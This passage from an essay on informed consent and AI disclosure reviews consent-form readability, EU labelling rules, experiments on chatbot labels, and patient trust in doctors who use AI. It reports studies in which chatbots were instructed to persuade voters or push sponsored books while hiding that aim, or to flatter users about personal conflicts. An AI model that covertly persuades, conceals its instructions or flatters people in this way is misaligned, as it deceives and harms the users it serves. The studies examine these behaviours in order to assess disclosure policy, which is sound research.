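Both participants in the pair of drug cases understand all that they hear, so the cases show that understanding is not sufficient for valid consent when a researcher conceals a risk. They can't show what happens when the researcher conceals nothing and the participant fails to understand. The argument relies on Dawn's case for that, but she is unusual. Most of the Argentine participants said they had read the whole form, and three-quarters of the people in Emanuel and colleagues' experiment said they had read theirs carefully. They had not waived anything, but had tried to understand the form and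 believed that they had.

On Bromwich and Millum's account, whether a person's consent counts depends on what a fair opportunity to understand is. Emanuel and colleagues note that the average consent form needs the reading skills of a 16- or 17-year-old, while 54% of American adults read below the level expected of 11- or 12-year-olds. A hospital that hands these adults such a form has disclosed the facts on paper, but it has hardly given them a fair chance to understand. Read this way, the account places a demanding duty on whoever discloses the information, but one they can fulfil. A researcher can write a clear form, translate it and check what the participant has understood, though she can't guarantee that he understands it.

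The requirement that people know what they are agreeing to is also vague enough to cause problems. The Belfast patient knew he was joining a trial, but if he thought it would give him the treatment that suited him best, he arguably agreed to something other than what the researchers offered.

In *Reimagining Informed Consent* (2024), the legal scholar Valerie Gutmann Koch argues that the reasonable-patient standard has encouraged doctors to disclose as much as possible, mostly to protect themselves, and to treat a signed form as proof that they have done their duty. She cites a study of more than 3,500 decisions in American clinics, of which 9% met its criteria for informed decision-making. She would keep the current disclosure rules but add a new element to the patient's claim, which is whether that particular patient understood the risks, benefits and alternatives. This would give doctors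 a reason to use methods such as teach-back, which current law does little to encourage.

Koch anticipates the complaint that such a rule would be hopelessly inefficient, but proof seems the harder problem. A patient who brings a claim has usually suffered an injury, and may sincerely believe that she never understood a risk she has only forgotten. Trial participants were less able to name a risk the longer researchers waited to test them, and lawsuits come to court years after treatment. Doctors might also grow reluctant to offer complicated treatments to patients who are very ill or read poorly, since they are the most likely to fail a test of understanding. A duty to take reasonable steps to check understanding and record the patient's replies would give doctors much the same incentive without making them liable for every misunderstanding.

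The dispute changes when nobody asks for permission. Bromwich and Millum can defend a consent that rests on patchy understanding because it still gives permission, which a notice does not. A waiting-room sign about AI keeps the hospital from concealing the software and lets journalists and regulators ask about it. But it does almost nothing for a patient who reads it and doesn't understand it, and a doctor who relies on it can't say that the patient agreed.

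## Do people act differently once they are told?

If people understand a notice and still act exactly as before, that is some evidence that the notice contained no material fact, since a fact that people give weight to should change at least a few of their decisions. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of disclosure. An identity label tells people only that a message or conversation partner is AI. An intent disclosure tells them what someone has set up an AI system to achieve, and how. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires only the identity label.

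### A campaign chatbot in three versions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the two kinds of disclosure using a chatbot much like the one that argues with voters about a transport tax. In the last week of July 2026, they asked 1,500 British adults to rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it with the chatbot, and rate it again. All participants learned that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to do so.

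Participants differed only in what they saw around the chat. One group saw no label. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person, followed by a banner that stayed on the screen throughout the chat. The remaining participants saw the same card with an added intent disclosure, which named the position the chatbot would argue for, explained that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to keep quiet about it, and quoted part of those instructions. Their banner also mentioned the instruction to change their opinion.

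| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| Identity label | 13.1 |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 6.3 |

An experiment that finds no difference may have had too few participants to detect one, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test on the identity label. Instead of starting from the usual assumption that the label has no effect, researchers assume that it has an effect big enough to matter and check whether the data contradict that. They have to set the smallest effect that matters beforehand, and these two chose 3.7 points in either direction. The 90% confidence interval for the label's effect ran from a fall of 1.97 points to a rise of 2.08, so they could reject any effect of 3.7 points or more.

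The 3.7-point margin is generous, since a label that reduced a 12.6-point shift by that much would have blocked more than a quarter of the chatbot's influence. But the result was more precise than the margin required, and even at the end of the interval most favourable to the label, the label blocked only about a sixth of that influence.

Participants noticed the label, and 97.8% of those who saw only the identity label remembered it. But they didn't need it to know they were talking to an AI chatbot, because 98% to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been. Almost a third of the unlabelled group (29.5%) even remembered a label they had never seen.

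Participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chat, but the intent disclosure told them something new. It reduced the estimated shift on all 60 policies. Participants who saw it looked harder for flaws in the arguments and found the chatbot more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group (3.4 on average against 3.0), so they weren't resisting persuasion by leaving early. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, which gives campaigns a reason not to volunteer their intent.

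A typical disclosure of intent might have less effect than this card. The card combined the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The instruction to hide the goal is the most damning, and a campaign whose chatbot admits its goal would have no such instruction to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and they note that people may get used to such cards. But the effect could be larger for real voters, who could close the window as soon as they read the card, whereas participants had to chat for at least two rounds.

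The results don't show that the people who saw the intent disclosure ended up with better opinions. The chatbot argued from facts and evidence, some of it presumably sound, and a person who resists a good argument because of who is making it loses the benefit of it. Spece and colleagues found much the same when a cardiologist disclosed his stake in the hospital. The disclosure made people warier but didn't help them judge the advice. Still, a fact is material if people would give it weight, and these participants clearly gave weight to the chatbot's intent.

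One disclosure worked and the other didn't, perhaps because a disclosure changes behaviour when it tells people something new that they can act on. Participants already knew they were talking to AI, but they didn't know its instructions. Once they did, they could discount its arguments.

### Labels on text and pictures

AI is harder to recognise in a piece of writing than in a live chat, so people should learn more from an identity label on text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some read nothing about the author. Their 2025 preprint identifies the model as GPT-4o and dates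 the fieldwork to July 2024.

Of those who saw no label, only 31% thought that AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had and the rest weren't sure. The label therefore gave many people new information, and 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. But the label made no difference to their opinions. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, and the rise with the AI label was within about two points of the rise with no label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a similar finding that an AI was about as persuasive in conversation whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a human.

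This supports the second half of the rule, that people must be able to act on what they learn. Someone reading an argument for paying athletes can judge the reasons without knowing who wrote them, and learning that AI wrote them doesn't help her find the weak ones. The wording may also have mattered. Gallegos and colleagues described the author as an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which is closer to a recommendation than a warning, and they suggest that a plainer or more sceptical label could work differently. They also chose policies that few people had firm views on. Unlike participants overall, older participants responded less favourably to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

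Photographs differ because people take them as evidence that something happened. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first of their two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small but reliable effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) A label stating that someone had manipulated the image lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations.

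The "AI-generated" label had little or no effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the same experiment, labels calling the image manipulated or false made people less willing to share it. People may share a fake picture because it is funny or suits their politics, and learning that AI made it doesn't remove either reason. An "AI-generated" label can still matter to other decisions.

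People can also treat a label about how an image was made as a guide to whether the accompanying claim is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes a study in which participants did this. Labels on AI images made them more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

### Warnings about flattery

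Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In earlier experiments, talking to a flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair a quarrel. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning would help. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

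Some participants saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth read the same warning plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The identity label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But people who saw the warnings were about as sure they had been in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

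The evidence that the warnings didn't reduce the chatbot's influence is stronger for people's willingness to make amends than for their belief that they were in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect that mattered. The data rule out an improvement of that size in willingness to make amends after the harsher warning, though not quite after the milder one. For people's belief that they were in the right, the best estimates were falls of 0.08 and 0.09, and the data are compatible with falls of about 0.2. The warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11, which the researchers count as a real effect, so they may have reduced people's certainty almost as much as their opinion of the chatbot. Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot that flattered, so it can't show how much influence a warning could have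 removed.

Even if the warnings had some effect, it was small. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings didn't change, and that people may think such warnings apply to others. Another possible explanation is the wording. The banner said that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong, although the researchers had told it to take the user's side. A woman who asks whether she treated her sister badly can't apply that warning unless she already knows whether she was wrong. If the banner had quoted the chatbot's instruction to find her behaviour reasonable, she would have known that its approval was no evidence that she had behaved well. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test an intent disclosure of this kind, like the one on the campaign chatbot.

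Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, makes the bolder claim that disclaimers can backfire, because some readers take them as a sign of honesty and trust the advice more. The study's 52 respondents, mostly men and mostly with a master's degree, rated short paragraphs about finance, health or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. The respondents gave 378 ratings across 24 versions, or about 16 per version.

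The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people thought it had influenced them. People rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so the question can't have measured much. The idea that disclaimers increase trust comes from written comments, such as one respondent's that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. That reaction is plausible and a larger experiment could test for it, but these ratings don't show that disclaimers make people overconfident.

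### A bookshop with favourites

The most difficult result for the rule comes from a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to keep from a real catalogue. They had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards they asked participants whether the shop had favoured any books and, if so, which. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed nothing.

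| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranks them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists them first and describes them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

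The warning told shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products, and the labels showed which ones. Shoppers could choose another book at no cost. Under the rule, many should have done so, but more than half still chose a sponsored book.

The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence of no effect than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's equivalence test provided. The standard errors Salvi and colleagues report are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The labels may therefore have helped a little, but they almost certainly didn't halve the chatbot's influence.

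One possible explanation is that the shoppers didn't mind the sponsorship. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others on average, and someone who likes the sound of a thriller has little reason to care that its publisher paid for the recommendation. The other is that the shoppers didn't take in the notice. The low detection score is some evidence for this, but it isn't conclusive because people may have seen the labels without thinking of sponsorship as bias, as Salvi and colleagues suggest.

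Better evidence comes from what participants did after the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored. Participants could then choose again whether to keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. In the group that had seen the warning and labels, the share keeping their book fell by 5 points, about as much as in the two groups whose chatbot had pushed the books without either. If the labels had already given shoppers all the information they cared about, the explanation should have changed very little. "Sponsored" is a familiar word on shopping sites and means that somebody paid, but it doesn't disclose that the chatbot has instructions to persuade shoppers to choose the book.

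### Calls from a machine

In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) found the biggest effect of an identity label. They analysed a field experiment in which chatbots or human workers made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. These customers were curt, had shorter calls, and considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

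This result fits the rule. Many customers probably didn't expect a machine to sell so well, and once they knew, they could refuse to buy. The result also shows that an identity label can lose its effect as people get used to AI. Even in 2019 the effect was weaker among customers with experience of AI, and by 2026 nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised a chatbot without help. People may still mistake a machine for a human more easily on the telephone than in text, but the 80% figure is a poor guide to how people would react to a labelled chatbot today.

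Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing the chatbot's identity later in the process reduced the drop in sales. Late disclosure may help the seller, but it means the customer hears the pitch without knowing she is talking to a chatbot. EU law now requires notice no later than the first interaction.

The chatbot was as good as a proficient worker at selling, which isn't the same as serving the customer. People have reason to be wary of a tireless and skilful salesperson, whether human or machine, so the customers' reaction wasn't necessarily prejudice.

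Disclosure had a much smaller effect at YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that used a voice chatbot to call truck drivers. In an experiment with 11,000 drivers, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* that disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The two studies measured different things, but one likely reason for the gap is that a driver who ignores the call may miss paid work, while a customer who hangs up on a sales call loses very little.

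Xu and colleagues also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words such as "um" and "ah". This raised the probability of a response by over 5.6% and made conversations about a quarter longer. The results still improved when the chatbot both disclosed its identity and sounded human. A company can therefore comply with a labelling rule while designing a voice that weakens the label's effect.

### Job applicants and the AI interviewer

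Job applicants who learn that AI will assess them can withdraw, or they can change how they present themselves.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) covers 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. A random group of them had to complete an interview with an AI system before a recruiter looked at their application, and about 75% never finished it. The comparison group had no interview at that stage, so the study can't show how many of these people were avoiding the AI. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and people applying for many jobs might also skip one that long with a human interviewer.

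Some of those who dropped out probably weren't looking very hard for a job. Five months later, 16% of the dropouts had reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who took the AI interview and failed it.

Aka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Avery and co-authors with about 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Requiring a recorded interview that AI would evaluate cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. One group had a live online interview instead, but recorded and live interviews differ in more than who evaluates them. To isolate the effect of disclosure, an employer would have to give everyone the same interview and tell only some of them that AI would evaluate it. Laws like New York's make this difficult.

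Applicants who stay may behave differently. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. In one, participants seeking a place in an exclusive research pool ranked eight descriptions of themselves, four analytical and four intuitive. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical descriptions higher than those who expected a human assessor. Freelancers applying for a real event-planning job on the hiring site Upwork showed the same tendency. On a seven-point scale from intuitive to analytical, they rated themselves 4.41 when they expected AI to assess them and 4.02 when they expected a human recruiter, although the researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

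In another study, participants described how they approached tasks. Some did so without expecting to be assessed, which gave a rough measure of what participants were really like. Participants described themselves as slightly more analytical when they expected a human assessor, and more analytical still when they expected AI. If an employer had required a score above 6 out of 7, 27% of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment.

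People who were told that AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical because they assumed that AI values analysis over emotion and intuition. The effect disappeared when researchers first asked participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. It shrank but didn't disappear when participants learned that AI would do the early assessment and a human would make the final decision.

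The notice therefore gave applicants new information, and they acted on it. But they relied on a stereotype of AI, because nobody had told them what this algorithm assessed. An event planner who plays down her feeling for people may be hiding the quality that the software scores. New York City requires employers to name the qualifications and characteristics their software assesses, so applicants have less need to guess. Such disclosure would also help employers, who otherwise learn mainly what applicants believe about AI.

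### When nothing changes

If people behave the same with or without a notice, the fact it disclosed may have been immaterial to their decision, or the notice may have failed to convey a material fact in a form they could use. In the first case, rewording the notice is a waste of effort, though there may be other reasons to keep it, such as letting regulators see who uses AI. In the second, dropping the notice would leave people without information they need.

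A notice can fail to change what people do because they miss or misunderstand it, because they already know what it tells them, or because it gives them no way to use the information. The studies above include examples of more than one of these explanations.

| Disclosure that made little or no difference | Evidence about the notice | More plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label on the campaign chatbot | 97.8% remembered it, but nearly everyone already knew | The notice had nothing to add |
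| "Expert AI" label on written arguments | 94.6% believed it, and many wouldn't have guessed | The fact was immaterial to whether the arguments convinced them |
| Warning that the chatbot flatters | Trust in the chatbot fell | The notice failed, because people couldn't tell when the warning applied |
| "Sponsored" label on books | Detection was low, and a fuller explanation still changed some minds | The notice probably failed, at least in part |

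The identity label on the campaign chatbot made no difference, but that doesn't prove people are indifferent to whether they are talking to a machine, because almost everyone in the experiment already knew they were. Similarly, under medical law a doctor needn't mention a risk that the patient already knows about, however serious it is.

For the written arguments, the better explanation is that AI involvement was immaterial, but only to the decision that Gallegos and colleagues studied. Whether AI wrote a case for paying student athletes didn't affect whether readers agreed with it. A patient might still care that AI had drafted her doctor's reply, because she is deciding whether to rely on someone's knowledge of her case rather than judging an argument. She might respond by ringing the clinic.

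Researchers can separate the two readings by first checking what people can correctly report about the disclosure, then changing the notice without changing the fact it discloses. A good test would keep the sponsored books and persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop but replace the general warning with the chatbot's actual instructions. If shoppers who could explain those instructions still bought as many sponsored books, it would be fair to conclude that they don't mind a sales pitch for a book that appeals to them.

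## Does disclosure cost the discloser trust?

A patient who learns that AI drafted her doctor's message may call the clinic to check it, and she may also think less of the doctor. That lower opinion gives doctors and hospitals a reason not to disclose AI use, and it can hurt patients if it discourages them from following good advice.

### The penalty

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One version didn't mention AI. The others stated that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

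| | AI not mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating by a small amount, between 0.16 and 0.41 standard deviations. The three AI versions didn't differ significantly from one another. A doctor who used AI for paperwork lost nearly as much trust as one who used it to choose treatments, so participants may have been reacting to the word "AI" more than to what the doctor used it for. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that people rated identical medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI was involved,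 even alongside a doctor.

People in other professions also lose trust when they disclose AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with the grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Gentler wording, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, didn't prevent the loss. Schilke and Reimann's 2025 journal article reports a loss of trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

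Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss of trust to three impressions. People think that someone who uses AI is departing from the normal way of working, is less committed to the job, and is producing work that doesn't reflect their own judgement. The researchers found these worries in written interviews, then ran an experiment in which disclosure strengthened all three and so lowered trust. In their example, a personnel manager admits to shortlisting candidates with ChatGPT, and her colleagues may then trust the shortlist less even if it is good.

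### What the doctor does with the software

Two German experiments suggest that patients distinguish between uses of AI when they learn enough about them. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine four visits to an eye doctor, who examined images of the retina and recommended what to do next. In some versions, AI software only highlighted features of the images. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before deciding.

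In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when the software highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Several participants commented that they would prefer the doctor to reach a diagnosis before looking at the software's answer, so the researchers tested this on another 570 people.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decisions (out of 7) |
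|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.17 |
| Saw highlighted features alongside the images | 5.51 |
| Saw highlighted features after making her own assessment | 5.54 |
| Saw a suggested diagnosis alongside the images | 4.87 |
| Saw a suggested diagnosis after making her own assessment | 5.35 |

Trust in the doctor fell only when she saw the AI's suggested diagnosis alongside the images. When the AI highlighted features, trust was higher than for a doctor without AI. A suggested diagnosis did not reduce trust if the doctor had reached her own view first. One participant explained that the AI finding seemed purely supportive because the doctors had already stated their diagnosis.

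The participants were about 25 on average, and most were employees studying part-time, so older patients with eye disease might react differently. The researchers excluded about a fifth of the second experiment's respondents for misremembering how the doctor had used AI. The pattern was much the same with them included, but a busy patient could easily miss such details.

In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) asked 1,185 US adults about recommendations from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator, and a doctor with AI. A risk calculator is an older kind of software that applies simple arithmetic to facts such as age and smoking. The odds that participants trusted a recommendation rather than distrusted it were about 26% lower with the calculator than with the doctor alone, and about 56% lower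 with AI. So a good part of the drop in trust seems to occur when any computer helps a doctor decide. The description of AI may have contributed to the rest, because participants had read that AI can't always explain its predictions, while calculators can.

Lower trust didn't always make people less willing to follow advice. In Rossi and colleagues' survey, participants were about as likely to say they would act on a recommendation from a doctor using AI as on one from a doctor alone. In the first German experiment, willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the versions. All four of the imagined eye examinations had found something worrying, and a patient may follow the advice to be safe even if she dislikes how the doctor reached the decision, whereas she loses nothing by ignoring a stranger's advertisement.

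### Openness that helped, and labels that cost little

*In AI We Trust (or Don't)* (Bansal, Matta and Diaz-Ordonez, 2025) reports a scenario experiment with 655 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Greater transparency increased trust in both the doctor and the AI. According to *Transparency is vital for AI usage in health care, patient-provider relationship* (Semancik, 2026), the researchers meant openness about how the clinic uses AI, such as a doctor discussing how much she relies on it for a diagnosis, rather than an explanation of how the algorithm works.

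They had expected trust to rise further if the AI was accurate, but accuracy left it unchanged or lowered it. Bansal suggests that people fear doctors will stop thinking for themselves if the software is too good. That fits the German comments but is hard to reconcile with the rash experiment by Bracic and colleagues, in which accuracy persuaded people more than any other factor. The studies had different settings and measures, and Bansal warns against concluding that accuracy doesn't matter.

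Telling patients that AI drafted a reply to them is closer to a disclosure that hospitals already make. Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University's health system in North Carolina surveyed people who were mostly patients there. Participants read invented exchanges about a repeat prescription, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. The researchers varied both who actually wrote each reply and the author named on its label.

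Participants preferred the AI's replies to the doctors' by 0.30 points out of 5, probably because they were longer and more detailed. A label naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label, and by 0.13 compared with a label naming a human. The researchers found no sign that the effects of text and label depended on each other, so they should roughly add up. A patient who receives an AI-written reply labelled as such would then still be about 0.2 points more satisfied than one who receives an unlabelled reply from a doctor. The penalty was no larger for the possible cancer than for the prescription. But the survey measured satisfaction with a message, and a satisfied patient may still trust the sender a little less.

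### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. The advertisement experiment compared a doctor who mentioned AI with one who didn't, so it largely measured what people think of doctors who use AI. Bansal and colleagues' hypothesis was about how open a doctor is about the AI she uses. A doctor could lose trust by using AI and regain some by being open about it, so the experiment's result and the hypothesis can both be true.

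A doctor who uses AI secretly looks to her patients like one who doesn't use it, so the advertisement experiment comes closer to showing what she risks by disclosing it. Bansal's comparison is more relevant if her patients already assume that she uses AI, but the Pew survey suggests that most patients don't assume this yet.

Some people who saw the advertisement that didn't mention AI may have assumed that the doctor used it anyway. So in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), Reis, Choi and colleagues compared doctors who used AI with doctors who said they never did. The penalty appeared again among 1,030 US adults, who were also less willing to travel, pay or wait for a doctor who used AI. For willingness to make an appointment, the published statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 to 0.41 in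 the earlier experiment. Each participant rated three advertisements this time, which makes the gap look larger, and some people may also have found "never uses AI" attractive in itself.

An advertisement also gives people little else to judge by. A patient in a consultation can see whether her doctor listens, and may have known him for years. Focus group participants in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally said that their own doctor's use of AI wouldn't change their opinion of him, and many took it as a sign that he was keeping up to date. People may misjudge how they would react, but the advertisements and the German consultations all involved unfamiliar doctors, which probably made the penalty larger than it would be in an established relationship.

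All of these experiments, including the one at Duke, used hypothetical scenarios. UC San Diego Health has used AI to draft replies to real patients since spring 2023, and it adds an automated notice when a clinician uses a draft. It could find out whether patients who receive the notice trust their doctors less, change doctors more often or ignore more advice.

### The motive to keep quiet

Concealing AI use avoids a loss of trust only if nobody finds out. In Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments, trust fell most when a third party exposed the use of AI. Someone who cares only about being trusted would therefore weigh the certain, smaller loss from disclosure against the risk of a larger loss from exposure. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, that person would expect to lose less trust by concealing AI use whenever the chance of exposure was below one half.

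Readers are unlikely to detect AI use reliably by themselves. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with expertise in machine learning to judge summaries of research papers. The participants couldn't reliably tell which summaries AI had written or edited, though they were confident that they could. Their guesses still influenced their ratings, so an honest author whose writing resembles AI output can be penalized too.

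A doctor who doesn't disclose AI use also gets the credit for writing the reply. Participants at Duke were no more satisfied with a reply labelled as human than with an unlabelled one, which suggests that they assumed a person had written it. If one hospital discloses and another doesn't, the second keeps that advantage. Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025) note in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* that hundreds of institutions have adopted the tool that UC San Diego uses, without clear guidelines on telling patients.

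A mandatory rule would remove the advantage of staying silent only if someone enforced it. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure could make people comply, for instance if employers used AI detectors. But false accusations from detectors would make matters worse. UC San Diego's automated notice is a better model because it doesn't depend on each doctor's willingness to disclose, though it can't cover a doctor who pastes a patient's question into a chatbot on her own phone.

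The trust penalty for disclosing AI use might shrink as AI becomes ordinary, since one of the three impressions behind it is that using AI is unusual. There is little sign of this so far. People who knew AI well and used it often still trusted disclosers less in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. In the 2026 advertisement experiment, the penalty was larger among participants under 45, who are probably more familiar with AI, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

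### Poor reasons and good ones

A loss of trust doesn't prove that a fact is material. In Hatherley's example, prejudiced patients would trust a doctor less because of the doctor's sexuality, but that wouldn't make it material. The legal standard is the reasonable patient, so it matters why people trust the doctor less.

Some of the reasons for distrust are poor. Participants marked down the doctor who used AI for administration, though using software to book appointments has no bearing on a doctor's competence. AI being unusual is also a weak reason, since every useful medical tool was unusual once. The worry that a doctor who uses AI is making less effort is sometimes fair. She may miss something if she spends less time on a scan, but saving time on her notes may leave her more time for the patient.

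The worry that the advice no longer reflects the doctor's own judgement is a good reason to trust her less. Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in which people who had to make their own assessment first were less likely to follow wrong advice from AI. In their own study, participants trusted the doctor less in the version where she was most at risk of making that mistake. A patient who knows how her doctor used the software can ask what the doctor thought before seeing its answer, or seek a second opinion.

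A fact can be material even if many people react to it for poor reasons. A reasonable patient could act on knowing that AI played a part in a diagnosis, so that fact is material even if other patients simply dislike computers. With booking software, nearly all the reasons for reacting are poor ones, so a doctor can usually leave it unmentioned unless a patient has made clear that she cares.

Expecting patients to reason badly is a weak excuse for withholding a material fact, as it was for Montgomery's obstetrician. The German results suggest that a doctor who expects patients to react unreasonably to AI should give them more detail. Participants trusted a doctor who used AI as much as one who didn't if they learned that she had made her own diagnosis first.

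### Telling anyway, or telling with context

Cavalier and colleagues argue for disclosure despite the lower ratings, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from and hiding it would widen the power gap between them and their clinicians. The loss they measured was also small, with 78% of participants satisfied when the label named AI and 81% when there was no label. Their results also support disclosure in another way. If patients assume the doctor wrote an unlabelled reply, the trust preserved by not disclosing rests partly on a mistake.

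According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, Longhurst and his co-authors at UC San Diego also saw a practical reason for disclosure, because they thought patients might notice replies that didn't sound like their doctor and begin to doubt that the messages were genuine. Members of the hospital's AI committee had questioned whether a notice was necessary, since clinicians use other shortcuts in their writing.

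The case for disclosing AI use only with context is that the bare fact tells patients too little. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that mere disclosure will mean little to patients, while technical details, risks and benefits may overwhelm them. Rossi and colleagues hope that explaining AI's role in a specific clinical decision could strengthen trust. This is a good argument about what a disclosure should include, but a hospital shouldn't use it to postpone telling patients until it has found a reassuring explanation.

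The people who choose the context for a disclosure also have an interest in making it sound reassuring. In the 2025 advertisement study, Reis and colleagues advise doctors to emphasise the potential benefits of AI to patients, as a way to regain their trust. At Duke, researchers asked participants to rank five disclosure statements written to make patients comfortable with automated tools. The most popular, and the shortest, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Duke is adopting it, but "automated tools" could mean a spelling checker, and "written by Dr. T." overstates the role of a doctor who approved a machine's draft.

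UC San Diego's notice also avoids the word "AI", but it gives patients more information. It says that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor, so a patient can learn that software wrote some of the text and that her doctor takes responsibility for it. The notice is honest only if the doctor did review and edit the draft, so a hospital that attaches it automatically needs to check that she did.

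## Does consent shift responsibility for harm?

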